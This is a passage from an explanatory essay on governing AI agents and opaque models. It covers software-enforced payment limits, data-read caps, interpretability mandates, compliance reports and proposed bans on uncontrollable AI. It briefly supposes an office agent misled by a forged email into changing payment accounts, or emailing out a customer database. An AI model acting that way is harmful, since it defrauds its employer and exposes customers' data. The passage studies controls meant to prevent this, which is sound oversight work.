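Constraining the agent would mean letting it prepare payments only to accounts that a clerk has already approved. The payment software has to enforce this limit, because the agent would have to interpret an instruction never to change an account, and a forged email might lead it to make an exception. If the software rejects every new account the agent submits, preventing this particular fraud no longer depends on the agent's judgment.

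The managers can add compensating controls for the faults they haven't found. A cap of $20,000 a day limits the loss from mistaken payments, much as a trading limit would. A dollar cap doesn't protect customer data, and an agent could email the whole database in seconds. The company could let the agent read only 50 records an hour, so that copying 10,000 would take more than eight days, but this helps only if someone checks the logs in that time.

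Managers have no good test for open-ended tasks such as the agent's business plans, so the agent hasn't failed one. The 2011 guidance was more lenient with models that a bank couldn't validate than with models that failed validation. This is sensible for a new type of loan, because repayment records will eventually let the bank check the model, but comparable records may never exist for open-ended office work. Applied literally, the guidance could therefore be most lenient with the uses that are hardest to test.

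Effective challenge would also be limited. The wholesaler's reviewers may be expert and independent, but they can change only the agent's permissions and instructions. If the developer replaces the model overnight, they have to start their review again. The wholesaler would need a contract that guarantees notice of changes and lets it keep the old version while its reviewers test the new one.

Given these results, a cautious wholesaler would let the agent prepare payments to approved accounts and draft documents for staff to check, but would not give it unrestricted access. The company can set these limits without a theory of how the model works. It does need to know which of the agent's mistakes would be unacceptable, and these become harder to list as the agent gets more tools.

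### What a legal mandate might produce

Supporters of a mandate hope it would lead to better models, and the additive pneumonia model, which was both readable and accurate, offers some encouragement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that better interpretability would help people deploy advanced AI safely in high-stakes settings. A legal deadline would give developers a reason to pay for the research, but they can't use a method that hasn't been invented. A deadline set too early might lead them to adopt whichever technique looks most convincing, as some lenders may already have done with SHAP.

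Paper compliance is easier to predict. Few hiring audits have appeared in New York City, and Knight Capital's staff assessed their controls mostly by listing the ones they already had. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi fears that frontier developers could game compulsory risk reports in a similar way. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. A company may reasonably promise more in a voluntary policy than it wants courts to enforce, so the separate framework alone isn't evidence of bad faith. He also finds that existing risk reports often contain details that embarrass the developers, so they aren't empty paperwork.

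Amodei proposes having independent evaluators work inside the companies. Thezvi welcomes this but complains that developers, partly to protect intellectual property, have not given evaluators the full access that "employee-like" implies. The EU's highest court faced the same conflict between access and secrecy over credit scores, and let an authority or court see the secrets on the applicant's behalf. A law on frontier AI could give evaluators similar access and require the reports to go to someone with the power to reject them.

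A mandate could also lead companies to use simpler models, as SCHUFA did with its credit score. A frontier developer can't do this, because no simple model can write software or hold a conversation as well as a large one. But its customers can simplify the system around the model, as UpDoc did by leaving the insulin dose to a fixed algorithm. A mandate would then have an effect even if nobody understood the language model any better.

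The last possibility is that lawmakers exempt the hardest cases. American bank agencies did this in 2026 when they left generative and agentic AI out of their model guidance. They argue that rules written too early go out of date. But the OCC's later framework is for its own examiners, so the guidance addressed to banks is still less detailed for the most opaque systems than for an ordinary credit model.

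Lawmakers could instead prohibit the hardest cases. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which they consider too powerful for people to control. Under a ban, no one would have to decide how much understanding of these systems is enough, but someone would still have to decide which systems are beyond control, and would need much of the same evidence. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes even a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

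Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass a bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could resist the effort.
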